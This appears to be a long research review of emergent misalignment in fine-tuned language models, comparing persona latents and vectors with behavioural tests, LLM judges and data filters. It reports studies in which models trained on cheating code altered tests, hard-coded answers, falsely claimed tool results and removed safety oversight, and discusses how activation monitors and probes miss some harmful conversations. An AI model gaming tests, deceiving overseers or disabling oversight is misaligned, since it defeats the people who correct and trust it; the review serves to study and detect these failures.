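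Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer with probability $p$, independently each time. The chance of seeing none in $n$ answers is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that could plausibly escape notice, we set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 1,100 answers, $p$ is about 0.27%, so a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly one misaligned answer in 370. At that rate, a deployed model handling a million such questions a day would give about 2,700 misaligned answers.

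A larger test would bound the rate more tightly. If the true rate were 0.1%, a test of 1,100 answers would find no cases about a third of the time, because $e^{-1.1} \approx 0.33$. The chance of finding none falls to 5% with 3,000 answers and is negligible with 10,000. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% at the same 5% level would take 30,000 answers.

At such low rates, the grader's mistakes can noticeably affect the score. The answer behind the 0.1% score, for example, was ambiguous. But the models trained on correct data in nine subjects all scored zero. If each gave 1,100 answers, the grader judged 9,900 without a false alarm, so it was probably reliable enough for a test several times larger.

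The calculation also assumes independent answers, but 25 answers to the same question are weak evidence about how the model would answer other questions. A model might behave badly only when someone asks about inheritance disputes, and no number of answers to the original 44 prompts would reveal this. If we treat the prompts themselves as the sample, the limit is about 3/44, or 7%, so about one in fifteen similar prompts could reliably draw out a misaligned answer and the test could still have included none of them. Adding prompts would help much more than collecting more answers per prompt.

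The comparison was also unfair to the output test because the test used a cutoff. The grader rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and only ratings of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. If the bad data had moved many answers from 1 to 2 or 3, the score would have stayed at 0%. The latent's activation is continuous, so it can show small changes. A fairer test would use the average rating of the same answers, compared with the average for a model trained on clean data. That average might not have risen with 5% bad data either, in which case the claim for the latent would be much stronger.

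### Easier ways to find the bad data

A developer who suspects a dataset can read some of it. By the same arithmetic, reading 60 randomly chosen examples would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 300 bad examples in a 5% mixture.

This works only if the reader recognises a bad example. One subtly wrong answer in the health data recommends a daily low-dose aspirin before using a sauna, to prevent nosebleeds. A doctor or a check with a good language model would probably find the error, since aspirin makes bleeding worse, but a hurried reviewer might miss it.

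Latent #10 can also help to screen data before any fine-tuning. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with it, the wrong advice in the training data became easier to predict, and the correct advice mostly became harder to predict. This explains why training on bad advice would strengthen the latent, since a stronger latent directly reduces the model's prediction error on that advice. Using the change in error to identify incorrect data gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.82 for individual examples and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect. These are decent results, but the method still needs to be compared with a judge that reads the advice.

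Developers can also test a fine-tuned model on the subject of its training. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of insecure code, scores on a test for code vulnerabilities rose above baseline at a lower share than scores on the other behavioural tests. Someone who had trained a model on code would naturally run such a test. This result doesn't show whether the vulnerability test would have reacted at 5%, but it does show that the latent was compared with a less sensitive output test, the broad misalignment score.

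The text that reasoning models write before answering is another source of evidence. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice or insecure code. Some of these models then described themselves as having a "bad boy persona", or mentioned "AntiGPT" or "DAN", a well-known jailbreak character. A language-model judge found such references more often after training on bad advice than after training on good advice. Here a persona was visible without a sparse autoencoder. OpenAI warns that this evidence may not remain available in future models, and models that answer without written reasoning don't provide it.

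These alternatives are weaker when the bad signal isn't in a dataset that people can check. Wang and colleagues worry about future training in which the grader rewards cheating that nobody can detect. A warning from inside the model would be more valuable in that case.

### Deception in a model that scored 0%

Wang and colleagues tried a mild version of that case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 solutions that cheated on coding tests, for instance by altering the tests or writing the expected answers into the program. The model scored 0% on the core misalignment test, yet latent #10 was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the models trained on insecure code or bad advice.

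This looks like a success for the latent until one sees the other output tests:

| Test | Trained on cheating | Trained on honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming results from tools it can't use | 17.8% | 6.6% |
| Removing safety oversight to reach a goal | 45.7% | 22.9% |
| Inventing facts about events after its training | 8.3% | 4.3% |

The model was more deceptive, and ordinary questions could reveal this. The core test missed it because its 44 prompts and its rubric are about malice and crime, and pretending to have looked something up isn't malicious in that sense.

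The latent's one advantage was that it rose on the original 44 prompts, which would have given a developer who had run only those prompts a reason to look further. But it wouldn't have shown them where to look. Steering the original model with latent #10 increased oversight sabotage and invented facts, but not false claims about tools. To find latents connected with the deception, Wang and colleagues repeated the search with the three new tests. They found one latent for characters who lie to each other and another for descriptions of crimes. Steering with either one increased all three behaviours. Again, they found the useful latents after the behavioural tests had defined what to look for.

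### Searching without knowing the behaviour

Model diffing would be more impressive if it could find a problem that nobody had described. The original search relied on prompts already known to elicit misalignment and on a grader that could recognise it, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking step without those prompts. They took 100 examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets and ranked the latents by how much fine-tuning increased their activation.

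The four latents with the strongest effect on misalignment all ranked in the top 100. "Sarcasm/satire" was 45th, "sarcasm in fiction" 47th, the toxic persona 58th and "sarcastic advice" 73rd. Someone who read descriptions of the top 100 would have found toxic speech and three kinds of sarcasm, and would have had good reason to investigate, because none of these belongs in a dataset about car repair or personal finance.

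But 57 latents rose more than the toxic persona, and we can't tell from the ranking which of them matter. Two of the original ten weren't in the top 1,000. Steering had identified the important latents, but it needs a behaviour to measure, and Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well it would work without one. It would also help to know how often the top 100 includes an equally sinister latent after harmless fine-tuning, because if that is common, the list is a poor warning of problems.

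The ranking also averaged results over nine misaligned models. A developer usually has only one, although in the main search a single misaligned model was enough to find the most relevant latents.

### Would a simpler direction have done as well?

Latent #10 is the best-known success of persona latents, but Wang and colleagues compare it with other latents and not with a linear probe or a difference in means, the main alternatives in the previous section's benchmarks. They could easily have computed both, since they had nine misaligned models and matching models trained on correct data.

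OpenAI's researchers say that sparse autoencoders helped them make progress faster than simpler representation engineering did. This report of their experience deserves some weight because they had apparently tried both. The autoencoder gave them a ready list of hypotheses, each with texts that people could read, and similar latents came up across the fine-tuned models they examined. Speed of discovery is a separate benefit from accuracy, and the benchmarks didn't measure it.

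The nearest comparison comes from smaller open models. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a difference in means to find a single direction that, when added, makes a normal chat model misaligned. Removing the same direction also re-aligned models that had become misaligned through training on other datasets. So a sparse autoencoder does not seem necessary, at least for steering a model into or out of misalignment. The direction came from comparing activations on aligned and misaligned answers, so the answers had to be sorted first.

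Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a fairly easy auditing problem. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it without much sampling, and a set of suitable prompts existed. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes inside the model, and an autoencoder trained on the base model still fitted the fine-tuned ones. They expect that researchers might need other tools to audit a model after long and varied training, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models together.

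### What a misalignment score depends on

The early-warning claim compares the latent with a single number, which depends heavily on how it is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual measurements and offers a replacement called EMERGE. It notes that most studies use no more than about fifty questions, and some use fewer than ten. It also cites work by Gupta and others in which the misalignment rate for the same answers changed substantially when the judge or threshold changed.

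EMERGE replaces the single rate with eight: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 per behaviour, and each behaviour has its own rubric. The model answers each open-ended prompt ten times. By the earlier arithmetic, no hits in 4,000 answers for one behaviour would limit its rate on those prompts to about 0.075%. No hits across the 400 prompts would limit the share of similar prompts that reliably produce the behaviour to about 0.75%, compared with 7% for a set of 44 prompts.

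Two judges from different families, GPT-4.1 mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, score every answer from 0 to 100, where 100 is fully aligned. By default, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. Because the judges may use the scale differently, Domingues and colleagues calculate the change from the original model to the fine-tuned one separately for each judge, then average the two changes. They also check whether the ranking of models holds at thresholds from 10 to 50.

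How a test treats refusals can matter just as much. Suppose a model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 60 are refusals and 8 show the unwanted behaviour. The rate is 8% if refusals count as answers and 20% if they don't. EMERGE includes refusals for behaviours like dangerous content, where refusing is the right response, and excludes them for behaviours like hallucination, where a refusal gives the judge nothing to check. In their core test, Wang and colleagues instead drew a new answer whenever the model refused or wrote something incoherent, off-topic or satirical.

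Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. Some misaligned models had nearly the same broad misalignment rate but very different profiles across the eight behaviours. The broad rate alone could not distinguish these models, just as a score of 0% did not reveal the deception in OpenAI's cheating model.

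These results don't test the 5% mixtures, because EMERGE covers neither GPT-4o nor its latents. But they do make the original comparison look lopsided, since it compared a latent chosen from 2.1 million for its effect on misalignment with a set of 44 prompts and a strict cut-off. A fair test would compare the latent with a broad behavioural profile of the same models, with clean-data controls for both and an alarm threshold fixed in advance.

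## Follow-up studies: where misaligned personas come from

OpenAI's researchers guessed that misaligned personas form during pretraining, so that fine-tuning on bad advice brings back a character the model had already learned. This would be hard to show from outputs alone, because a newly learned character and a revived one could give the same answers. Later studies have looked for similar directions in open models, traced them back through training and tested what happens when they are missing. Other researchers have explained much of the same behaviour mainly from the models' outputs.

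### Similar latents in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated OpenAI's search in two Gemma models, a Llama model and a Qwen model. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the resulting models gave misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time. They compared each misaligned model with a copy of the original model fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to cancel out changes caused by the subject. They then read descriptions of the 200 latents that differed most for each subject and used these to choose 126 latents across the four models.

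A fifth of these latents, when used for steering, made an aligned model misaligned while keeping incoherent answers at 10% or less. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced 62% misaligned answers, compared with 35% for that model's most misaligned fine-tune. In Llama and Qwen, the strongest latents reached 25% and 16%, less than fine-tuning did.

As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random latents from the same top-200 lists. These latents averaged at most 0.2% misaligned answers, while the chosen ones averaged 2.2% to 4.6%. So a latent's description gives some information about its effect, even though most of the chosen latents failed. How much a latent had risen during fine-tuning did not predict its effect.

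The latents also suggest that there is more than one misaligned persona. On the same prompt, one Gemma 2 latent produced megalomania, another produced rigid rules about gender, and a third produced calls for mass mobilisation. Sorting the answers of misaligned models, as EMERGE does, could also reveal this variety, but it wouldn't identify internal changes that can cause each kind of answer.

### A million web documents

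Vetter and colleagues then asked what kind of text these latents come from. They took one million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, and ranked them by how strongly each of 23 latents responded. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of coercion and domination, and sarcastic opinion posts. This shows what the latents respond to, but it can't show which text produced them because the models' training data is secret.

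To test whether such documents taught the model its misaligned personas, the researchers fine-tuned models on them, which mostly didn't bring the personas back. They turned documents for three latents into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the human-written content. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was also incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs based on the same documents, misalignment in Gemma 3 27B rose to 10.4%, with incoherence just under 10%. Pairs based on random documents gave 4.0% misalignment.

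The latents therefore helped to find more harmful content, but the prediction about human-written text failed. Random selection is also a weak baseline, because a language model could search the web for villains and manipulation without access to activations. The researchers already used a language model to score the documents that the latents retrieved.

A more direct test is to change a model's pretraining data and measure how its behaviour changes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with text about AI systems, and found that realistic scenarios of AI behaviour reduced misalignment more than fiction about well-behaved AIs. Such experiments can show without persona directions that certain documents cause misalignment, but they take far more compute than ranking documents.

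### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied when persona vectors form, using 17 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages) from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. Because a model at this stage can't follow instructions such as "be evil", they described a malicious character called Alex and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do.

The "evil" vector reached its full steering strength after about 12 billion tokens, while a vector for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. In a second model, Apertus-8B, vectors were already present at the earliest available checkpoint, but most of the "evil" ones had almost no effect on the finished chat model.

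The closest test that uses only outputs is to ask each checkpoint to continue the story and count how often Alex behaves badly. The vector method needs examples from this same test, so when a vector "forms" depends partly on when the model can write an intelligible villain, and the underlying representation could have formed earlier.

Early vectors still steer the finished chat model, which outputs alone could not have shown. But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so the part they share accounts for about 9% of a vector's squared length. Steering results also can't identify a unique direction, so calling the early and final vectors "the same persona" is generous. The study included no fine-tuning on bad data, so it doesn't show that emergent misalignment uses these vectors.

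### A subspace chosen in advance

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) made that connection in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then fed it the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of them as careful, so any difference in activations came from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences, a set called a subspace.

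The subspaces for medicine, finance, sports and code overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 is complete overlap and random subspaces would score 0.0008. However, subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so overlap across subjects is not unusual. Nadaf also found that the persona subspace overlapped with the style subspace by only 0.18, which is better evidence that the persona subspace is distinct.

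Nadaf defined the persona subspace without using any misaligned model, then removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random vector produced none. This is the clearest case of an experiment confirming a prediction based on an account of the model's internals.

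But the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The share of its answers that followed the narrow training fell from 90% to 0%. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. The random control was also imperfect, because it matched the size of the removed subspace but not how much of the model's activity that subspace carried.

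Several other results were negative:

- Removing the subspace from the weight updates, instead of the activations, left misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% without the intervention.
- Removing it from the activations of a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.
- Editing it out of the finished weights did not last. The model misbehaved again at the same steering strength as before, and about 97% of the newly extracted persona directions lay inside the space that Nadaf had cleared.

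Nadaf also measured how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed the model towards them slightly more than the same code presented as teaching material, but ordinary chat data pushed it more than either. After 375 steps, the order of the two code datasets had reversed, with 1.8% to 5.2% of answers judged misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the teaching version. The first-step measurement didn't use the persona subspace, so even if it had predicted these results, it would have been only indirect evidence for the subspace.

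"Pre-existing" here means present before the bad fine-tuning. The model had already learned to be a chat assistant by then, so Nadaf's experiment can't show whether the subspace came from pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide evidence about pretraining, but neither study follows one direction from pretraining to a misaligned model.

### Predicting the spread from answers alone

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, then used a judge to measure how often they did so on other subjects. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate on the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate on another. They found that

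$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. As a made-up example, let $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 0.6$. A model that gives unsafe medical answers 90% of the time would then give unsafe answers on the other subject about 41% of the time. At 50% on medicine the figure would be 16%, and at 10% it would be 4%.

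For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe answers. Changing the learning rate or the length of training only changed where a model fell along the line.

The formula needs no activations, but somebody must first measure several models on both subjects, so it can't predict the rate on a subject that nobody has tested. It also doesn't explain why the two rates move together. A shared persona is one possible explanation, so the formula is compatible with the internal account.

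The line also suggests a more mundane explanation for Nadaf's main result. A model that gives no bad advice on its training subject should give almost none elsewhere, whatever prevented it from learning. To show that the persona subspace matters specifically for the spread of bad advice to other subjects, an experiment would have to remove the subspace while the model still learned the narrow task.

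The two approaches' results conflict more directly over layers. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only three consecutive layers, unsafe behaviour spread less if those layers were late in the model. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself questions, the slope $\beta$ was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. Steering with a difference in means worked best in the middle layers and showed no such trend. So knowing where a direction controls a trait isn't enough to predict which layers will make the trait spread when trained.

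### A dark persona or a damaged one?

The persona account suggests that a misaligned model has swapped its helpful character for a malicious one. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that the model also becomes worse at playing characters in general. They asked models from four families to answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and repeated each question ten times.

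GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time originally, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less consistent when the same character faced the same question again. Tests of general knowledge showed no detectable loss. When given no role, most of the misaligned models rated all moral concerns as important. Original models playing toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, so the misaligned models' answers don't fit a simple switch to one of these characters.

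Costa and Vicente then checked whether the activations for different characters had become more alike in one Qwen model. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the variation between characters effectively occupies:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one direction. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 2. In the last layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was half a percentage point. Here the questionnaire results suggested the internal change, and the activations modestly supported it. The Qwen evidence is also hard to interpret because training on either kind of code roughly halved the coherence of that model's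 open-ended answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, also reject the idea of a general evil persona. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each test prompt was from the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models they had instructed to be evil did not consistently show this pattern. The method uses activations but no persona direction, and it makes its prediction before fine-tuning.

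That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model. For three of the four datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which a judge could have noticed from the text alone. Still, the comparison with prompted models counts against the view that emergent misalignment is equivalent to an instruction to be evil.

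Some of the behavioural evidence fits the persona account. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on answers from an evil character caused stronger and more consistent misalignment than training on incorrect advice, and did less damage to the model's abilities.

Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of bad data produce the same direction. In one Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that in Qwen2.5 models, medical advice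 and insecure code had the most similar directions of any pair, though the similarity was only 0.27 after they corrected for patterns common to all activations. Nadaf's subspaces overlapped more, but they came from descriptions given to one unmodified model, not from models that had become misaligned separately. A model could represent reckless speakers in similar ways and still be changed differently by different harmful datasets.

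### Which data will cause misalignment?

Drake and Eberstadt also compared a persona direction with a test that uses only the training data. They fine-tuned all the weights of 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on four datasets and had the training answers rated for how explicitly harmful they were.

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
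| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The ratings didn't predict the order of the four misalignment rates, but a measure of how much the persona direction helped the model fit its training data did. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that fine-tuning draws on the persona when this is an easy way to reduce training error.

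This result is promising because reading the data, the obvious method that doesn't need the model's outputs, failed. But a random ranking of four datasets would be right one time in 24, and the measure came from models that had already finished training, when a developer could just ask them the test questions.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) looked beyond the text of the data using influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's later behaviour. The examples identified as causing the most misalignment differed from model to model. A judge that reads only the examples would rate them the same way for every model, so finding the most harmful ones seems to require some information about the particular model, but that information doesn't have to come from a persona direction.

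## Monitoring and auditing: projections against judges and output tests

A developer could read persona directions during a model's conversations with users, while screening training data, and when auditing a finished model. An LLM judge or a text classifier could do each of these jobs by reading the text instead. A projection takes less compute per item, but it needs access to activations, while a judge works on any text. Few studies compare persona projections with judges directly, and one common way of scoring a projection can't show which is better.

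### Why agreement with a judge proves little

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are sycophantic. A judge finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 others. If we treat the judge's labels as the truth, a perfect detector seems to miss 20 cases and raise 20 false alarms, while a detector that copies all the judge's mistakes gets a perfect score. Agreement with the judge can therefore show that a projection is a substitute that uses less compute, but not that it detects anything the judge misses.

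The judge's filtering also affects the vector itself. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes vectors for six traits. The first toxicity and sycophancy vectors did badly in validation, partly because the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, misclassified responses and partly because Llama's refusals left few usable examples. Generating more responses and switching to the stronger GPT-4.1 solved both problems. Judges can also disagree. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, the judges' scores correlated at 0.75, but their agreement had a kappa of only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

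One way to avoid the problem is to measure something that needs no judge. *ContextEcho* also checks whether a model breaks a simple output rule, which a short program can verify. Human labels are another option. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found high agreement between their trait judge and people, but a judge can agree with people on average and still miss rare cases. A more informative test would be to have people label the responses on which the projection and the judge disagree, without knowing which method flagged them.

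A third option is to test whether the projection helps predict later behaviour. Researchers could record the projection and the judge's score after the third turn of a conversation, then check whether the model has endorsed a false claim by the fifteenth. They would first predict this from the judge's score alone, then add the projection and see whether the prediction improves. A random direction and a text classifier trained on the same outcomes would serve as controls. If the projection still improved the prediction, it would contain information about the outcome that the judge's score and the classifier's output did not.

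### Watching conversations

Lu and colleagues had language models play the user in long conversations with three open models, then projected the average activation of each response onto their Assistant Axis. All three models drifted from their usual character in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users had asked for particular creative voices. A monitor that used only a threshold on this projection would flag a model for writing a villain's speech on request, whereas a judge that reads the request can recognise that the speech is appropriate.

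Monitors can also combine the two methods. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* recommends using a low-compute probe to choose which conversations get a check that needs more compute, though its estimate of the compute saved assumes that obtaining the activations requires no extra compute. The paper leaves open whether activations reveal dangers that text doesn't.

Suppose a probe catches 64% of bad conversations at a 5% false-alarm rate, like the monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are bad, the probe flags 640 of them and 49,950 harmless ones. The judge then has to process only about 5% of the traffic, but the other 360 bad conversations never reach it.

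Customers who use a closed model through an API usually can't compute projections. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) offers them a drift detector that compares each prompt with reference texts, which users can write themselves, and shows which one matched. The paper describes it as the first known published detector for persona drift in closed models.

The best evidence on whether monitors need the original activations comes from Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They gave models stories from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, once with a hint about the user's preferred answer and once without. The monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Comparing the model's two answers gave the correct label without a judge.

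The monitor was a small set of trained weights that became active only after the conversation ended. One version could use the activations from the original conversation. Three others had to predict the same labels from an altered replay through the same model. The table shows their AUROCs and those of two simpler methods.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
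| Asking the model, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its original answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Trained monitor, paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Trained monitor, same text in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained monitor, same chat with a new system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained monitor, original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

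The original activations improved on the best replay by at most 0.014. Nearly all of the 0.17 to 0.32 gain between the first and last rows came from training a monitor to read the conversation, but a researcher who compared only those two rows would have credited it to the activations.

The original activations had a larger advantage on stories where paraphrasing changed the label, meaning that small details of wording affected what the model did. The model's confidence was a much worse predictor on these stories, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the others. Original activations also helped predict whether Qwen3-14B would follow a hint it had not yet seen.

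These results make it less likely that a persona vector captures much that a well-trained reader of the same conversation would miss. They don't show that an outside judge would do as well, because every replay ran through the monitored model itself. They are also limited to answers with only two options and to trained monitors, which can use far more information than one projection provides.

### Screening training data

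Supporters make a stronger claim for projections in data screening. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* reports that persona vectors caught training examples that did not look obviously bad to people and that an LLM judge failed to flag. This would answer the circularity objection if those examples really do make the model behave worse. Removing them, retraining the model and comparing its behaviour would test that.

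Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, ran retraining tests of two persona-vector filters. The simpler filter projects the activation of a training answer onto the vector. The other, called projection difference, also generates the model's own answer $y'$ to the prompt $x$ and compares it with the training answer $y$:

$$s = \langle v,\; a(x, y) - a(x, y') \rangle$$

The subtraction can change which examples look worst. Suppose one training answer has a projection of 4.0 where the model's own answer has 3.3, and another has 2.6 where the model's own answer has −0.2. The simple filter ranks the first as worse, but the projection difference is 0.7 for the first and 2.8 for the second. Ranking by the difference makes the second look worse, because training on it would change the model more.

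The simple filter took 57 seconds to process 1,000 examples, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and influence functions took 1,161 seconds. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference roughly approximates an influence function that measures effects on the persona vector. The approximation ignores how the weights link one example to another, so it can fail when the training data and the resulting behaviour look very different.

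The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, then retrained them after filtering the data. When the bad examples were medical advice or extreme opinions, the projection filters reduced "evil" behaviour more than ordinary influence functions did. The simple filter sometimes failed completely on mistakes in school mathematics, which don't resemble malice but which a judge could find by checking the arithmetic.

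Kowal and colleagues also filtered OASST1, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised a base model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the simple filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. This saves a lot of data, but the safety gain is only 1.5 points. People had already labelled 2–3% of OASST1 as toxic, so removing those examples would be a natural baseline.

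*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison with a judge. Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model trained on 378,341 pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. The model normally refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They computed a direction for this behaviour by subtracting the average activation on refusals from the average on harmful answers. They then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched that direction. The judge ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one.

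They then removed the top-ranked pairs, retrained the model and measured how often it gave harmful answers. Without any filtering, the rate was 7.63%.

| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Gradient-based influence | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| LLM judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |

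The judge did better than the direction when Xiao and Aranguri removed few pairs, but worse when they removed many. The direction's lead of 0.75 points at 30,000 pairs is smaller than the differences between the three random removals, so it could be due to chance. Its lead was larger when they swapped the accepted and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing them. The harmful rate then fell to 1.66% with the direction, compared with 3.73% with the judge. When they swapped 12,000 pairs, the judge did better, with a rate of 4.63% against 6.33% for the direction.

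Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the direction, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. But the $30 doesn't include building the direction. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts to find 150 suitable ones. For each prompt, they sampled 100 answers with the extra instruction and 100 without it from each of two versions of the model, which makes 3.2 million answers for a judge to rate. At the same price per answer as in the ranking, rating them would cost about $2,100. The direction therefore saves money only if a developer can reuse it or build it from fewer examples.

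This comparison isn't fully independent of a judge, since a judge selected the prompts and scored the retrained models, though Xiao and Aranguri checked that judge against human labels. The comparison also favours the direction, because they built it for this exact behaviour, while the judge it was compared with rated toxicity in general. A judge asked to rate both toxicity and instruction-following did better than the toxicity judge in three of the six comparisons, but the direction still had the lowest rates at 30,000 pairs.

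Activations also helped find the behaviour in the first place. Xiao and Aranguri clustered training pairs and ordinary user prompts by how similar their activation differences were. One cluster contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, along with the training pairs that rewarded compliance. Nobody had specified this behaviour in advance, although a person had to notice that the cluster was a problem. Clustering the same texts with ordinary embeddings would show whether the model's activations were necessary.

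Another comparison shows why retraining is a better test of a data filter than agreement with labels. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* compared influence functions with WildGuard, a text classifier for harmful content. On an equal mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for influence functions. Yet it had no clear advantage when the researchers filtered the data with each method and retrained the model. In a set containing only bad career advice, removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful barely changed the misalignment rate of about 45%, while removing the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%. Recognising bad advice is apparently a different task from predicting which bad advice will affect the model's other behaviour. Persona vectors might help with that prediction, but this study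 didn't test them.

### An audit of 53 traits

In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues used persona vectors to map the character of two finished models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Their 53 traits covered clinical conversation, teaching, work as an AI agent, and general personality. For each trait, they compared the model's unsteered score, on a scale from 0 to 100, with its score under the strongest steering.

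A trait counted as "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It was "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and "intractable" if it started low and hardly moved, or if the model produced no usable examples. All nine agent traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Exaggeration was the most steerable trait in both.

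A full sweep over layers and steering strengths took 9.6 GPU-hours per trait for Qwen, or about 500 for the whole list. For gpt-oss it took 3.0 hours with answer length limited to fit the GPU's memory, and 12.6 hours on a larger GPU.

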